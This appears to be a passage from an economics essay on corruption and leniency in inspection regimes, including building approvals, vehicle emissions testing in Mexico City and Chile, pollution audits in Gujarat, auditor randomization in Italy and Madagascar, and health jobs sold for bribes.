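Ambraseys and Bilham describe the assembly of a building as "a process of concealment". Soil covers the foundations, concrete covers the steel, and plaster covers the concrete. For a few hours or days before the concrete is poured, an inspector can measure with a tape how far a steel bar runs into a wall. Once the concrete has set, he would have to scan the wall or cut into it. In the terms used for Delhi's licensing rules, verifiability is high until the concrete is poured and very low afterwards.

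Living in the building doesn't reveal the fault either. A block of flats normally has to support mainly its own weight and its contents. A strong earthquake shoves it from side to side, which strains the structure quite differently. Temblor quotes the engineer Mustafa Erdik as saying that the main difference between old and modern buildings is ductility, the ability to bend without breaking. A building can stand without ductility as long as it never has to bend far.

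Some simple arithmetic shows how long that could be. For an apartment building in Istanbul, Kenny assumes a 2% chance of a damaging earthquake each year, and a 10% chance that an unstrengthened building collapses when one comes. The chance that it falls within 30 years is then

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.10)³⁰ ≈ 6%

Now take a much worse building, one that is certain to collapse in the first damaging earthquake. Its chance of falling within 30 years is

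1 − (1 − 0.02)³⁰ ≈ 45%

An inspector who approved even this building at age 35 would have more than a 50% chance of reaching 65 before anyone found out, but would have received any bribe in the same week as the approval.

The delay also makes results a misleading way to judge inspectors. Suppose an office approves 1,000 buildings of the weaker Istanbul type. It might have no collapses for decades, the same record as an honest office, until an earthquake brings down about 100 of them within a minute. Bad driving licences can cause crashes every year, so a regulator who kept track might notice the pattern and close the office. Bad building approvals stay hidden until an earthquake exposes them together, and by then the office has had time to approve the whole district.

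Buyers do not reliably notice what the inspector missed either. Kenny reports that when California made sellers disclose that a property lay in an earthquake fault zone, prices in those zones did not change. After the Marmara earthquake, few Turkish householders were willing to pay to strengthen their homes, even with subsidised credit. Their reluctance may have been reasonable. On Kenny's assumptions, strengthening the Istanbul building costs about as much as the expected benefit over 30 years, even counting each life saved at $250,000. Building the strength in at the start is far cheaper, but the buyer is usually not there to see it done.

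Kenny suggests that countries with weak or corrupt inspectorates have fewer and simpler rules, limited to the buildings most at risk, and preferably rules that non-experts can monitor. A parent who has been shown what to look for can check the number of steel bars in a school wall against a picture. But she has to do this before the concrete is poured, and she could not see some faults at any stage, such as a drawing that follows the wrong edition of the code.

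## Vehicle emissions tests in Mexico City and Chile

A machine can measure a car's exhaust in a few minutes, so many governments require regular emissions tests and license private centres to carry them out. Drivers pay for the test and want to pass, and most of the harm from their exhaust falls on other people, so a centre pleases its customers by passing dirty cars. In Mexico City, drivers bribed technicians to cheat. In Chile, test stations passed more cars once a competitor opened in the same town, although nobody has shown that drivers paid extra.

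### Donor cars in Mexico City

From 1990 Mexico City required every vehicle to pass an emissions test twice a year. In 2003 a test cost 175 pesos (about $16). Drivers who failed could retake it as often as they liked within a two-month window, and every second attempt was free. A car that passed got a windscreen sticker, and drivers without a valid one risked a fine of $79 or more.

Mexico City's Federal District had 80 test centres, almost all of them private, and the government had tried to make the results hard to fake. A computer read emissions directly from the exhaust pipe, and nobody could type in a reading. Cameras filmed the centres, and officials made unannounced visits to check the equipment.

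But the technician still typed in which car he was testing. To pass a dirty car, he entered its details and connected the machine to a clean one, usually another customer's car that had just passed. Mexicans called the clean car an *auto madrina* (godmother car), or donor car. Staff could thus record an accurate reading under the wrong car, just as they could record a proxy driver's result under an applicant's name at Punjab's automated driving tests.

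In 2002 newspaper reporters took a car that exceeded the emissions limits to seven randomly chosen test centres, and six passed it for a "tip" of between $5 and $40. Seven visits with one car can't show how many owners paid bribes, but Oliva (2015), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, estimated this from the centres' records. An earlier draft (Oliva 2012) explains the method step by step and gives the same estimate.

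### How the readings gave the centres away

The records covered 1.6 million vehicles tested in 2003. Each record included readings for four gases at two speeds, the car's details and the exact time of the test, but no information on bribes.

The emissions of two cars tested one after the other should be no more alike than those of any other two cars. But if a technician uses a donor car, its readings appear two or more times in a row, recorded as those of different cars. The invented example below uses one gas and a legal limit of 200.

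| Order in the lane | Car | Recorded by an honest centre | Recorded by a cheating centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1999 hatchback | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 1984 pickup | 310 (fails) | 62 |
| 3 | 1987 van | 240 (fails) | 59 |
| 4 | 1996 saloon | 120 | 120 |
| 5 | 1993 saloon | 170 | 170 |

At the cheating centre, the owners of the pickup and the van have paid bribes, and the technician has tested the hatchback three times. The three readings differ slightly because a car's emissions vary from test to test. One run of such similar readings could be a coincidence, but a centre where these runs keep occurring is probably using donor cars.

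Oliva turned this into a statistical test by estimating, for each centre,

reading = γ × (previous reading in the same lane) + (reading predicted from the car, time and lane) + chance variation

γ should be about zero if testing is honest, and about 0.1 if one driver in ten used a donor car. The prediction allowed for the car's make, size, age and mileage. It also included readings from neighbouring lanes at about the same time, in case similar cars, such as several vans from one company, had arrived together.

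The test found evidence of donor cars at 63 of the 80 centres. At the usual 5% threshold, it would have flagged about four by chance if every centre had been honest.

Other patterns in the data support this interpretation. Consecutive results were most alike when the tests were only a few minutes apart, as would be expected if the technician had tested the same car again. At the most suspect centres, a car's age also predicted its recorded emissions less well, because many of the readings came from other cars. A second test, which compared the actual order of the readings with thousands of random reshufflings, flagged 75 of the 80 centres (all 80, according to an appendix to the draft).

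The 17 centres that the main test did not flag may still have cheated sometimes. If a technician used his own car as the donor for a single customer, that customer's reading would not match the one just before it.

### How many drivers paid

The correlation identifies suspect centres but not the drivers who paid bribes. To count those drivers, Oliva needed to know how many cars would have passed without cheating. She estimated each car's chance of passing from its age, make and other details, using results from the 10% of centres with the least evidence of cheating.

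A simple calculation gives the idea. The pass rate was 75.9% at low-cheating centres and 78.6% overall. If a share b of drivers paid and always passed, and the rest passed at the honest rate, then

0.786 = b + (1 − b) × 0.759

which makes b about 11%.

Oliva's main estimate comes from a model of owners' choices. Before each attempt, an owner could bribe the technician, take the test honestly, or skip it and risk a fine. An owner who failed the first attempt lost only time, because the second was free, but one who failed the second had to pay again. Owners therefore had more reason to bribe on the second attempt than on the first. Oliva observed neither the price of a bribe nor the value of an owner's time, but she could separate the two by comparing failure rates on first and second attempts.

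The model implies that 9.6% of owners paid bribes of about $20 each, which is within the range the reporters were charged. These owners had older cars, which could not earn an exemption from the city's rule keeping vehicles off the road one day a week.

Oliva treats 9.6% as a minimum because owners of dirty cars may have avoided honest centres. The cars tested there would then have been cleaner than average, and the honest pass rate she used would have been too high. When she used slightly more suspect centres as the standard, the estimate rose to 14%. The estimate also depends on the model's simplifying assumptions, such as that every owner faces the same price and knows his own car's chance of passing.

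The pass rates also suggest that bribery removed a fairly small share of the failures. If the low-cheating centres show the results of honest testing, about 24% of cars would have failed without bribery, compared with the actual 21%, so bribery removed about one failure in nine. In that case, many of the owners who paid would have passed anyway, and were paying for certainty or to avoid another visit. The true effect could be larger, because an owner may know that his car is dirtier than others of its age, which the records would not show.

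### Why stopping the bribes would have changed little

A dirty car could also pass without cheating, because its owner could keep retesting it. Emissions vary enough for a borderline car to fail in the morning and pass in the afternoon. In Phoenix, Arizona, according to research that Oliva cites, 8% of cars that passed on the first attempt failed an immediate retest, compared with 32% of cars that had needed a second attempt to pass.

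Take a car with a 40% chance of passing each time. Its chance of passing at least once is

1 − 0.6² = 64% in two attempts, and 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87% in four

In Mexico City, four attempts at the emissions test cost $32 in fees, and the owner could stop as soon as the car passed. A bribe cost about $20 on top of the $16 fee. Bribing saved time, but it cost about as much as four honest attempts, and neither option required a repair.

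Owners seem to have understood this. About 80% of retests took place on the same day as the failed test, too soon for most repairs. Oliva calculates that at most about 2% of those who came back had fixed their cars.

She then simulated a crackdown that made bribes too expensive for anyone to pay. Only about 0.4% of owners would have responded by getting their cars repaired. Most of the others would have accepted a greater risk of failing and tried again.

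A tougher package that also charged for every retest and roughly doubled the minimum fine had a larger effect. About 4% of owners then chose repairs, which cut emissions by 1,443 tons a year, about as much as the city's traffic emits in half a day. Oliva valued the resulting fall in deaths at $1.5 million, but the package cost car owners $3.7 million.

About $2.2 million of the owners' $3.7 million cost is extra fees paid to the test centres, which is a transfer and uses up no resources. The remaining $1.5 million is about the same as the benefit. However, the draft's conclusion gives the $3.7 million as the cost per test cycle, and there were two cycles a year. If that is right, the cost excluding the extra fees was about twice the benefit.

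The published article estimates the saving at 3,708 tons, more than two and a half times the draft's figure, and its abstract still describes the cost to owners as high. At the draft's average value per ton, 3,708 tons would be worth about $3.9 million, slightly more than the draft's estimate of the owners' costs, though the published cost estimate may have changed too. The finding about repairs holds despite these doubts. Ending bribery helps only if an honest test makes owners repair their cars, and this one mostly led them to retake it.

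Cheating continued after the study. In June 2016, three months after the area's first air quality alert in 13 years, Mexico's government announced new rules against the test-centre corruption that had let polluting cars stay on the road (*Mexico cracks down on capital's car pollution*, 2016). According to Solar Daily, inspectors would have to check the emissions recorded by each car's onboard computer. This would prevent the use of donor cars only if the computer's data also identified the car it came from.

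### What happened in Chile when a competitor opened

Chile also uses private test stations, but the government decides how many firms may operate in each town. Firms bid for ten-year concessions, and the winner's bid becomes the maximum fee, which nearly every station charges. Stations may not repair cars, sell parts or advertise. They can compete on location, speed and leniency.

Between 2015 and 2024, the number of competing firms rose in 13 of 63 local markets outside Santiago. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, used over 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old to see how existing stations reacted. They tracked cars by number plate and compared the same car at the same station before and after a new firm arrived, adjusting for the car's increasing age.

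After a competitor entered, a car's chance of passing the whole inspection rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The emissions and safety tests each contributed about 5 points. The emissions pass rate had been about 90%, so a 5-point rise roughly halved the failure rate. Vallenar, a small town north of Santiago, had a single station until March 2017. After a second one opened, the old station's pass rate rose sharply, and both stations' rates settled at a higher level.

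Pass rates began to rise about six months before the newcomer opened. The existing firms knew it was coming, and the researchers suggest that they were already building a reputation for easy passes. This is plausible, but the early rise could also reflect some other change in those towns. The estimates are smaller and noisier without a separate long-term trend for each station, though two alternative statistical methods gave results similar to the main ones.

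Barahona and colleagues looked at air quality to find out whether the extra passes were going to dirty cars. The pass rate could also have risen because competition made stations stop failing good cars through carelessness. Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% in the markets that gained a competitor.

That supports the researchers' account, but the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The estimate comes from 17 markets, only 7 of which gained a competitor, and its margin of error is wide. After two years the effect fades towards zero, even though pass rates stayed up. The estimate is also surprisingly large. The same paper estimates that Santiago's vehicle emissions are 31% higher than they would be with a single operator. For a rise of that size to increase total fine particles by 20%, vehicles would have to produce nearly two-thirds of them.

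The researchers found no detectable effect on road accidents, whether they counted vehicles involved, mechanical failures, serious injuries or deaths. They suggest that a driver with an undeserved safety pass may still notice bad brakes and either repair them or drive more carefully. He has much less reason to worry about his exhaust. Mechanical faults cause only some accidents, so a modest increase could also be too small to detect.

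### Leniency without a bribe

None of this proves bribery. A Chilean driver who gets an easy pass may have paid only the official fee, and the station gains by winning his business from a competitor. His pass would then not be a purchased approval like the Delhi or Illinois licences, but it can have the same effect on screening, since a dirty car stays on the road.

The researchers' model shows why stations might behave like this even when it makes them all worse off. Suppose 100 drivers need a $20 test and two stations serve the town. Leniency costs a station an expected $4 per car, because the government might take away its concession. If only one station is lenient, it attracts 70 drivers, and the other 30 go to the strict one to avoid the queue. Each station's earnings are as follows.

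| This station | If the other is strict | If the other is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | $1,000 | $600 |
| Lenient | $1,120 | $800 |

Each station earns more by being lenient, whatever the other does, so both are lenient and each earns $800 instead of the $1,000 it would earn if both were strict. A single operator running both would earn $2,000 by being strict and $1,600 by being lenient. It has no competitor to lose customers to, so even a small risk of punishment is enough to keep it honest.

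Heavier penalties could also work. With these numbers, once the expected cost of leniency exceeds $8 per car, each station does better by being strict, whatever the other does. Between about $5.70 and $8, each does best by copying the other, so the town could end up with two strict stations or two lenient ones.

Chile already enforces its rules fairly actively. Government agents make unannounced visits to each station about once a week, and the ministry rotates them so that they don't become too friendly with the staff. They check that the machines work and sometimes follow a car through its inspection. But they can't easily tell whether someone has manipulated a test, and the paper describes no regular rechecks of cars that have just passed. From 2015 to 2024, the government revoked only three concessions because the holder had issued certificates without an inspection.

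Bribery may still account for some of the extra passes. Barahona and colleagues acknowledge that an employee at a single-operator station could sell a pass without the owner's knowledge. They say their model would work equally well with employees competing for bribes and owners deciding whether to stop them. A single operator has less reason than a competing one to tolerate such sales, but a technician who can pocket $20 for a pass has the same temptation under either system.

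### Why American studies found smaller effects

American studies of the same question have found much smaller effects. In California, Thomas Hubbard found in 1998 that having a competitor in the same nine-digit postal code, a very small area, was associated with a pass rate of 80.2% rather than 78.4%. In New York, an extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised the 93% pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

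Barahona and colleagues argue that the markets in the American studies were already so competitive that one more station made little difference, because a driver whose nearest station was strict could go to dozens of others. On their account, most of the damage occurs when a second firm enters, and that had already happened in those markets. When they repeated the New York approach in Santiago, which has many stations, they also found no detectable effect.

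Hubbard's other finding fits this explanation. State inspectors in California failed cars at more than twice the rate that private stations did. If private stations were lenient nearly everywhere, comparing them with each other would reveal very little.

The Chilean evidence that the second firm matters most is thinner than the sample of 15 million inspections would imply, because only two of the 13 markets, Vallenar and Los Andes, went from one firm to two. The other 11 already had at least two firms, and most of them went from two to three. If a third firm added little, the average effect across all 13 markets should have been small, but it was large. Yet the paper's breakdown by number of firms shows little change from two to three. In its estimates for cars aged 15 to 20, the pass rate is 6.0 points higher with two firms than with one, 6.8 points higher with three and 9.1 points higher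 with four or more. The paper doesn't explain how these modest increases beyond two firms fit with the large average effect.

Unlike in Chile, many test stations in New York are also repair garages. A garage can profit from wrongly failing a car, by selling the repair, or from wrongly passing one, by winning a loyal customer. These incentives could partly offset each other.

### How much screening survives in Chile

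Barahona and colleagues also estimated total vehicle emissions under three arrangements, from which one can calculate how much of the test's benefit has been lost to leniency. In the table, emissions with one operator per market equal 100.

| | Santiago | Rest of the country |
|---|---|---|
| One operator per market | 100 | 100 |
| Present system | 131.3 | 118.6 |
| No emissions tests | 155.5 | 149.1 |
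| Reduction that single operators would achieve | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Reduction that the present system achieves | 24.2 | 30.5 |
| Share of the benefit that survives | 44% | 62% |

In Santiago, the share is (155.5 − 131.3) ÷ 55.5 ≈ 44%. More survives elsewhere because many of those markets already have only one firm.

These percentages can also be read as screening power. The calculation assumes that every car is either clean or dirty, that clean cars always pass, and that dirty cars get repaired if they fail. Suppose 16 of 100 cars are dirty, and a lenient station passes 9 of those and all the clean cars. The pass rate is 1 for clean cars and 9/16 for dirty ones, so screening power is 1 − 9/16 ≈ 0.44. The other 7 dirty cars get repaired, which gives 44% of the possible benefit. The figures of 0.44 for Santiago and 0.62 for the rest of Chile are averages of this kind, weighted towards the cars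 whose faults add the most pollution.

The Chilean tests seem to have kept roughly half their screening power, far more than the rough estimate of a tenth to a quarter for Delhi's driving licences. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the Delhi estimate used an outside test of driving skill, whereas the Chilean estimate uses the behavior of other stations as its standard. These estimates also depend on several assumptions.

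The most important assumption is that single-operator stations judge cars correctly. If they also pass some dirty cars, whether through bribery or carelessness, the true surviving share is below 44%. If they fail some clean cars, part of the apparent leniency at other stations is the correction of mistakes, and the true share is probably above 44%.

Santiago had more than one operator throughout the period studied, so its 44% estimate relies on the assumption that competition affects cars of each age there as it does in smaller markets with four or more firms. Any weakness in the comparison between one firm and several also weakens this estimate.

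The researchers also assumed that abolishing the tests would not change which cars people own or how they maintain them. They note that people would probably keep dirtier cars without tests, which would raise emissions further. If emissions without tests were 80% above the single-operator level instead of 55.5%, the surviving share in Santiago would be about 61%.

Finally, the estimates use hydrocarbon readings as a proxy for all local pollution and assume that failed cars get lasting repairs. In Mexico City, hardly anyone repaired a failed car. The Chilean evidence fits the repair assumption better, since failed cars were about 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to pass the following year. Some of that improvement would appear even without repairs, because cars that failed partly through bad luck tend to do better next time.

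If the assumptions are roughly right, even the weakened tests are worth having. Barahona and colleagues estimate that the present system in Santiago prevents about $179 of pollution damage per vehicle each year, at a cost of about $50. With a single operator, the system would prevent about $409, at a cost of $69.

The April 2026 paper concludes that only a single operator per market can solve the problem. The abstract of a later version, *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, says more cautiously that this arrangement "proves effective in reducing approval rates". Where a single operator is politically impossible, the April paper suggests assigning each driver to a station and either taxing switches or letting drivers trade places in a market. Either approach makes it harder for drivers to reward a lenient station with their business. A reform of pollution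 audits in the Indian state of Gujarat had the same aim.

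## Pollution auditors in Gujarat who were paid by the plants they audited

Gujarat, in western India, requires many of its dirtiest factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Until 2015 each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. For two years from 2009, four economists working with the state's regulator took that choice away from about half of 473 plants. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that this cut false passes by about 80%.

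### What the plants were paying for

Gujarat's High Court ordered the audits after farmers sued the state in 1995 for letting industrial waste run into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie funds evaluations of public programmes and helped pay for this one.) An auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, sampled its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the regulator. A plant risked closure if it filed no report, and closure or a fine if its report showed a violation. The audit was therefore close to an approval, though a plant with a bad report could keep running until the board acted.

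The scheme limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and let the board strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the board thought the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. The plants went to court to get the audits scrapped, partly on the grounds that the board ignored the results.

An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about Rs 40,000 (around $800). Plants under the ordinary system reported paying Rs 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could be bought for Rs 10,000 to 15,000. At those prices, many auditors probably skipped some of the samples.

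The audit fee was legal, and the researchers did not observe any payments on top of it, so these reports were not purchased approvals in the strict sense. But without bribes, plants, like drivers in Chile, could still take their business to someone more lenient. This may even have been safer than bribery for both sides, since there was no illicit payment to hide.

A conflict of interest created by legal fees is in one respect easier to fix than bribery, because a regulator can stop plants from choosing and paying their auditors. But a plant can still bribe an auditor it did not choose, so a reform that deals only with the official fee may replace the conflict of interest with bribery.

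### The four changes

The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat Rs 45,000, enough to cover an honest audit and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
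- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors got Rs 52,500 per audit, the next quarter Rs 40,000 and the least accurate quarter Rs 35,000, which kept the average at Rs 45,000.

A 20% chance of a backcheck may sound low, but it adds up. If each visit has an independent 20% chance, an auditor who invents the figures for ten visits faces a

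1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

chance that someone will recheck at least one of them.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. No one had told the auditors there that this could happen, so comparing their reports with the colleges' measurements shows how they reported when they expected no check.

### What the backchecks found

The clearest results are for particulates, the fine dust and soot from a plant's boiler, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but backchecks found that 59% did.

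The auditors' readings were also suspiciously alike. They put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the backchecks found only 19% there. The backchecks found more very clean plants and more dirty ones than the auditors did. Many auditors seem to have written down a number just under the limit without measuring anything, so a plant with excellent filters got much the same report as one with none.

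Auditors failed only 7% of plants for particulates. Even if all of those were over the limit, auditors still passed 52 of the 59 plants in every 100 that were over it, so the audit's screening power for particulates was at most 1 − 52/59 ≈ 0.12.

The next table covers eight air and water pollutants, using percentages calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system: auditors | Old system: backchecks | New system: auditors | New system: backchecks |
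|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pollutants | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Water | 81% | 54% | 65% | 55% |
| Air | 90% | 59% | 70% | 73% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points. The gap between audits and backchecks closed completely for air, but about ten points of it remained for water. Some auditors evidently still understated pollution, since 39% of particulate readings under the new system were just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

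The screening power of the audits rose from about 0.35 to 0.86, assuming auditors never failed a reading that was within the limit. Both figures are upper bounds because the table compares totals. If auditors did fail some readings that were within the limit, there were more false passes than the difference between the totals, and screening power was lower.

Backchecks are an imperfect check on the audits. Pollution varies from day to day, and plants knew when the auditor was coming, so they could have turned on their filters just for the visit. That might explain part of the gap between audits and backchecks under the old system, but most of the gap disappeared under the new system, which also scheduled audits in advance.

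### The same firms reported differently

One possible explanation is that the new system attracted more honest auditors. The researchers could test this because some audit firms (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second) worked under both systems at once.

Across all audit firms, readings were 15 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, the difference was 18 points. It should have shrunk in this comparison if the result came from the new system using better audit firms. The plants were assigned at random, so the result was not due to the new system being given dirtier plants.

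This is good evidence that the auditors already knew how to do the job and that their incentives had stopped them. The comparison is between audit firms, not individual auditors, so a firm may have sent its more careful staff to the plants where somebody might check their work. But that would also be a response to incentives, because the firm employed those people all along.

The same-firm evidence is weaker on accuracy itself. When the researchers subtracted the backcheck reading from the auditor's reading, the same-firm estimate was still in the new system's favour, but chance alone could produce an effect that large about 12% of the time.

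### Which change mattered most

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes produced the results, because all four applied to every plant under the new system. Duflo and colleagues thought the sample was too small to test the changes separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. Without backchecks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a side payment. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some backchecking.

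The accuracy bonus began a year after the rest of the new system. At the start of that second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a reading and the average). There was no similar rise under the old system. This is some evidence that the bonus had an effect, but the comparison is not randomised, and something else may have changed at the turn of the year.

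The bonus alone probably wasn't enough to make auditors report accurately. The researchers estimate that doing the work properly added about Rs 26,000 to the cost of an audit, while the most accurate auditors earned only Rs 17,500 more than the least accurate. On those averages, an auditor who cared only about that year's money would have done better by inventing the readings. Fear of being struck off, or of losing later work, presumably provided the rest of the incentive.

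The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that backcheckers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network, puts the fall at 28%.

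Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The regulator's penalties explain this fairly well, since an honest report carried little risk for a moderately dirty plant. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit.

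The size of the average effect depends on a few plants under the old system that had extremely high readings. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers think the high readings were genuine because those plants had records of violations.

Honest auditors also cannot screen plants that avoid the audit. Around 30% of plants in the study filed no report in a given year, and the researchers suspect that some of the non-filers under the old system were especially dirty.

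Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive, and their estimate of cleanup costs includes only equipment.

### What Gujarat kept and what it dropped

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but a court had mandated the audits and had to consent to the change, which it did in 2015. J-PAL reports that software has assigned auditors at random across the state since March of that year. Plants still pay for their audits, but the fee is fixed in advance.

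Gujarat's 2012 plan included the backchecks, but as of 2019 officials were still reading through the audit reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements, according to 3ie. A former official said the board had adopted only the feasible suggestions. 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have prevented the backchecks.

This omission is serious because backchecks were the part of the package best able to expose a secret payment. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how well Gujarat's present system works.

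Random assignment itself has lasted. In April 2020 the board announced that it would allot auditors for the coming year "through randomization", according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

The evidence on the quality of the audits is less encouraging. *Other important issues*, a chapter of the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, describes a check of 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Their air readings did not match the board's own inspection reports or the data from continuous monitors. The chapter doesn't give the size or direction of the mismatches, so they may reflect leniency, careless work or different sampling days. It concludes that the scheme's purpose was being defeated, but mainly because the reports were not public and most did not calculate a plant's total emissions.

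The board would have struggled to do much checking itself. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, the number of operating consents the board had granted under the main pollution laws more than tripled, while the number of samples it analysed each year rose by only a quarter.

### The rest of India

3ie reports that Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on versions of the Gujarat model but changed nothing. However, an order published by the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) provides for the board to pick auditors at random from a panel, so perhaps the order never took effect. Under the order, medium-risk plants could also submit an audit instead of having routine inspections.

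In August 2025 India's national government issued rules that require environmental auditors to be assigned at random and forbid them to take gifts or have financial ties to the plants they audit (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines. They also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company behind the project) among an auditor's roles, and it is unclear how this fits with random assignment. A new agency will monitor auditors' performance, but its listed duties do not include repeat measurements.

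Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address the conflict of interest when a plant pays its auditor. It also reports that nearly half the posts in India's state pollution boards were vacant. A former head of Bihar's board told the site that auditors can supply information about violations, but the authorities still have to act on it.

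### Random assignment in Italy and Madagascar

Italy made a similar change to how it chooses the auditors who oversee town budgets. Mayors used to choose them, but between 2012 and 2015 the government switched to a random draw as each auditor's term ended. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that had already switched with towns that had not yet done so. The switch raised towns' net budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mostly because they collected more property tax.

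The previous auditors had been close to the people they audited. Nearly a third lived in the town, and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. After the reform, both figures fell to 1% or less.

New auditors seem to have mattered here, unlike in Gujarat. In small towns, most of the improvement came where the auditor drawn was new to municipal auditing. Large towns could draw only experienced municipal auditors and still improved substantially, so changing incentives and breaking local ties must have helped too. The study measures the towns' finances, not the accuracy of their audits, so it is less direct evidence about screening. The reform was partly reversed in December 2019, when large towns won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

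Customs software at Madagascar's main port was supposed to assign each import declaration to an inspector at random. In *Corruption in Customs*, Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) looked for customs brokers (the firms that handle importers' paperwork) who got the same inspector far more often than random assignment would produce. They found that about 10% of declarations had been steered to particular inspectors. These declarations carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet the inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to report fraud.

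The researchers saw no bribes change hands, but they think brokers first paid the computer staff or the port manager to get the inspector they wanted. The inspectors already earned about 21 times the country's average income per head, so good pay had not kept the system honest.

When customs handed the draw to an outside organisation, the steering almost stopped, but it resumed within months because customs staff had begun withholding 7.2% of declarations from the organisation. The researchers discovered this by checking whether every declaration that brokers had registered had also gone into the draw.

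## Health jobs sold for bribes: a case where the hires were no worse

In most of the cases so far, bribes helped people and plants that an honest check would have stopped. The strongest contrary evidence concerns jobs. In *Jobs for Sale*, Weaver (2021) studied a health service in an unnamed developing country where women paid bribes averaging 17 months' salary to become supervisors. As far as he could measure, they were about as good as the supervisors an honest process would have chosen.

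### The posts and the bribes

The service relied on community health workers, local women who took mothers to hospital to give birth, checked on newborns, advised pregnant women on nutrition and helped treat tuberculosis patients. They earned a fee for each task. The new supervisors would earn a fixed salary. Each would typically oversee 15 to 25 health workers and would be chosen from that group. Of the 986 women in the data, 339 applied. The published tables imply about 66 posts, so roughly five women competed for each.

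Weaver's *Online Appendix for Jobs for Sale* describes how he got health workers to talk about bribes. Female interviewers met them shortly before the new supervisors started and again six months later. The interviewers paid one and a half times a normal day's earnings for an interview of one to two hours, and only 0.5% of the women refused outright. They asked both successful and unsuccessful applicants about bribes and recorded 189 bribe offers, 124 of them from women who did not get the job.

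More than half of the unsuccessful applicants gave no figure for a bribe, because they either refused to answer or said they had offered nothing. In about half of the sample, the figure for the winner's bribe comes from other health workers. If many of the applicants who gave no figure had outbid the winners, bribes would not explain who got the jobs. Weaver thinks this unlikely, since these women were poorer than those who reported an offer. When he filled in the missing offers with estimates, the results hardly changed. When he raised those estimates by a third, the weight on bribes fell by about two-thirds but was still clearly above zero.

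The hiring worked roughly like an auction with secret bids in which only the winner pays, according to a summary of an earlier version of the paper from the Center for Global Development, a think tank. But the highest bid did not always win, because the officials in charge treated each extra year of education as worth about 1.6 months' salary in bribes, and a political connection as worth about 4.7 months' salary. A woman with three more years of schooling than her rival could offer about five months' salary less and have the same chance of being hired. Bribes still mattered most. If we compare each winner with each of her losing rivals, we can identify the winner 82% of the time from the size of the bribes alone, and 88% of the time if we also use education and connections.

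### How Weaver judged the hires

Nobody knows for certain whom an honest process would have hired, or how well those women would have done. Weaver estimated both.

He started with 28 traits that might make someone a good supervisor, including education, reading ability, health knowledge, personality, problem-solving and past work. Among the women who became supervisors, he checked which traits were associated with improvements in their health workers' services over the next 20 months. He combined those traits into an index of predicted quality that he could calculate for every health worker, hired or not.

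Care improved more under supervisors who scored higher on the index. The share of newborns who got a check-up started at 78% and rose by about 11 percentage points more over the 20 months under a supervisor who scored one standard deviation higher. Each health worker under such a supervisor also helped with about 0.16 more hospital births a month, from a starting level of 2.6. Hospital births in the six months before the supervisors started show no sign that better supervisors were given teams that were already improving.

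Finally, he worked out who would have been hired in each area under two honest methods, a test of health knowledge and the official hiring rules, which were supposed to reward past performance as a health worker. The table gives the quality of each set of hires as a percentage of what the service would have got by always choosing the woman with the highest index score. The ranges reflect uncertainty about who would have applied.

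| Hiring method | Predicted quality of hires (best available = 100%) |
|---|---|
| Bribery, as it actually happened | 90.6% |
| Official rules, honestly applied | 86.1–90.5% |
| Health knowledge test | 82.3–84.2% |

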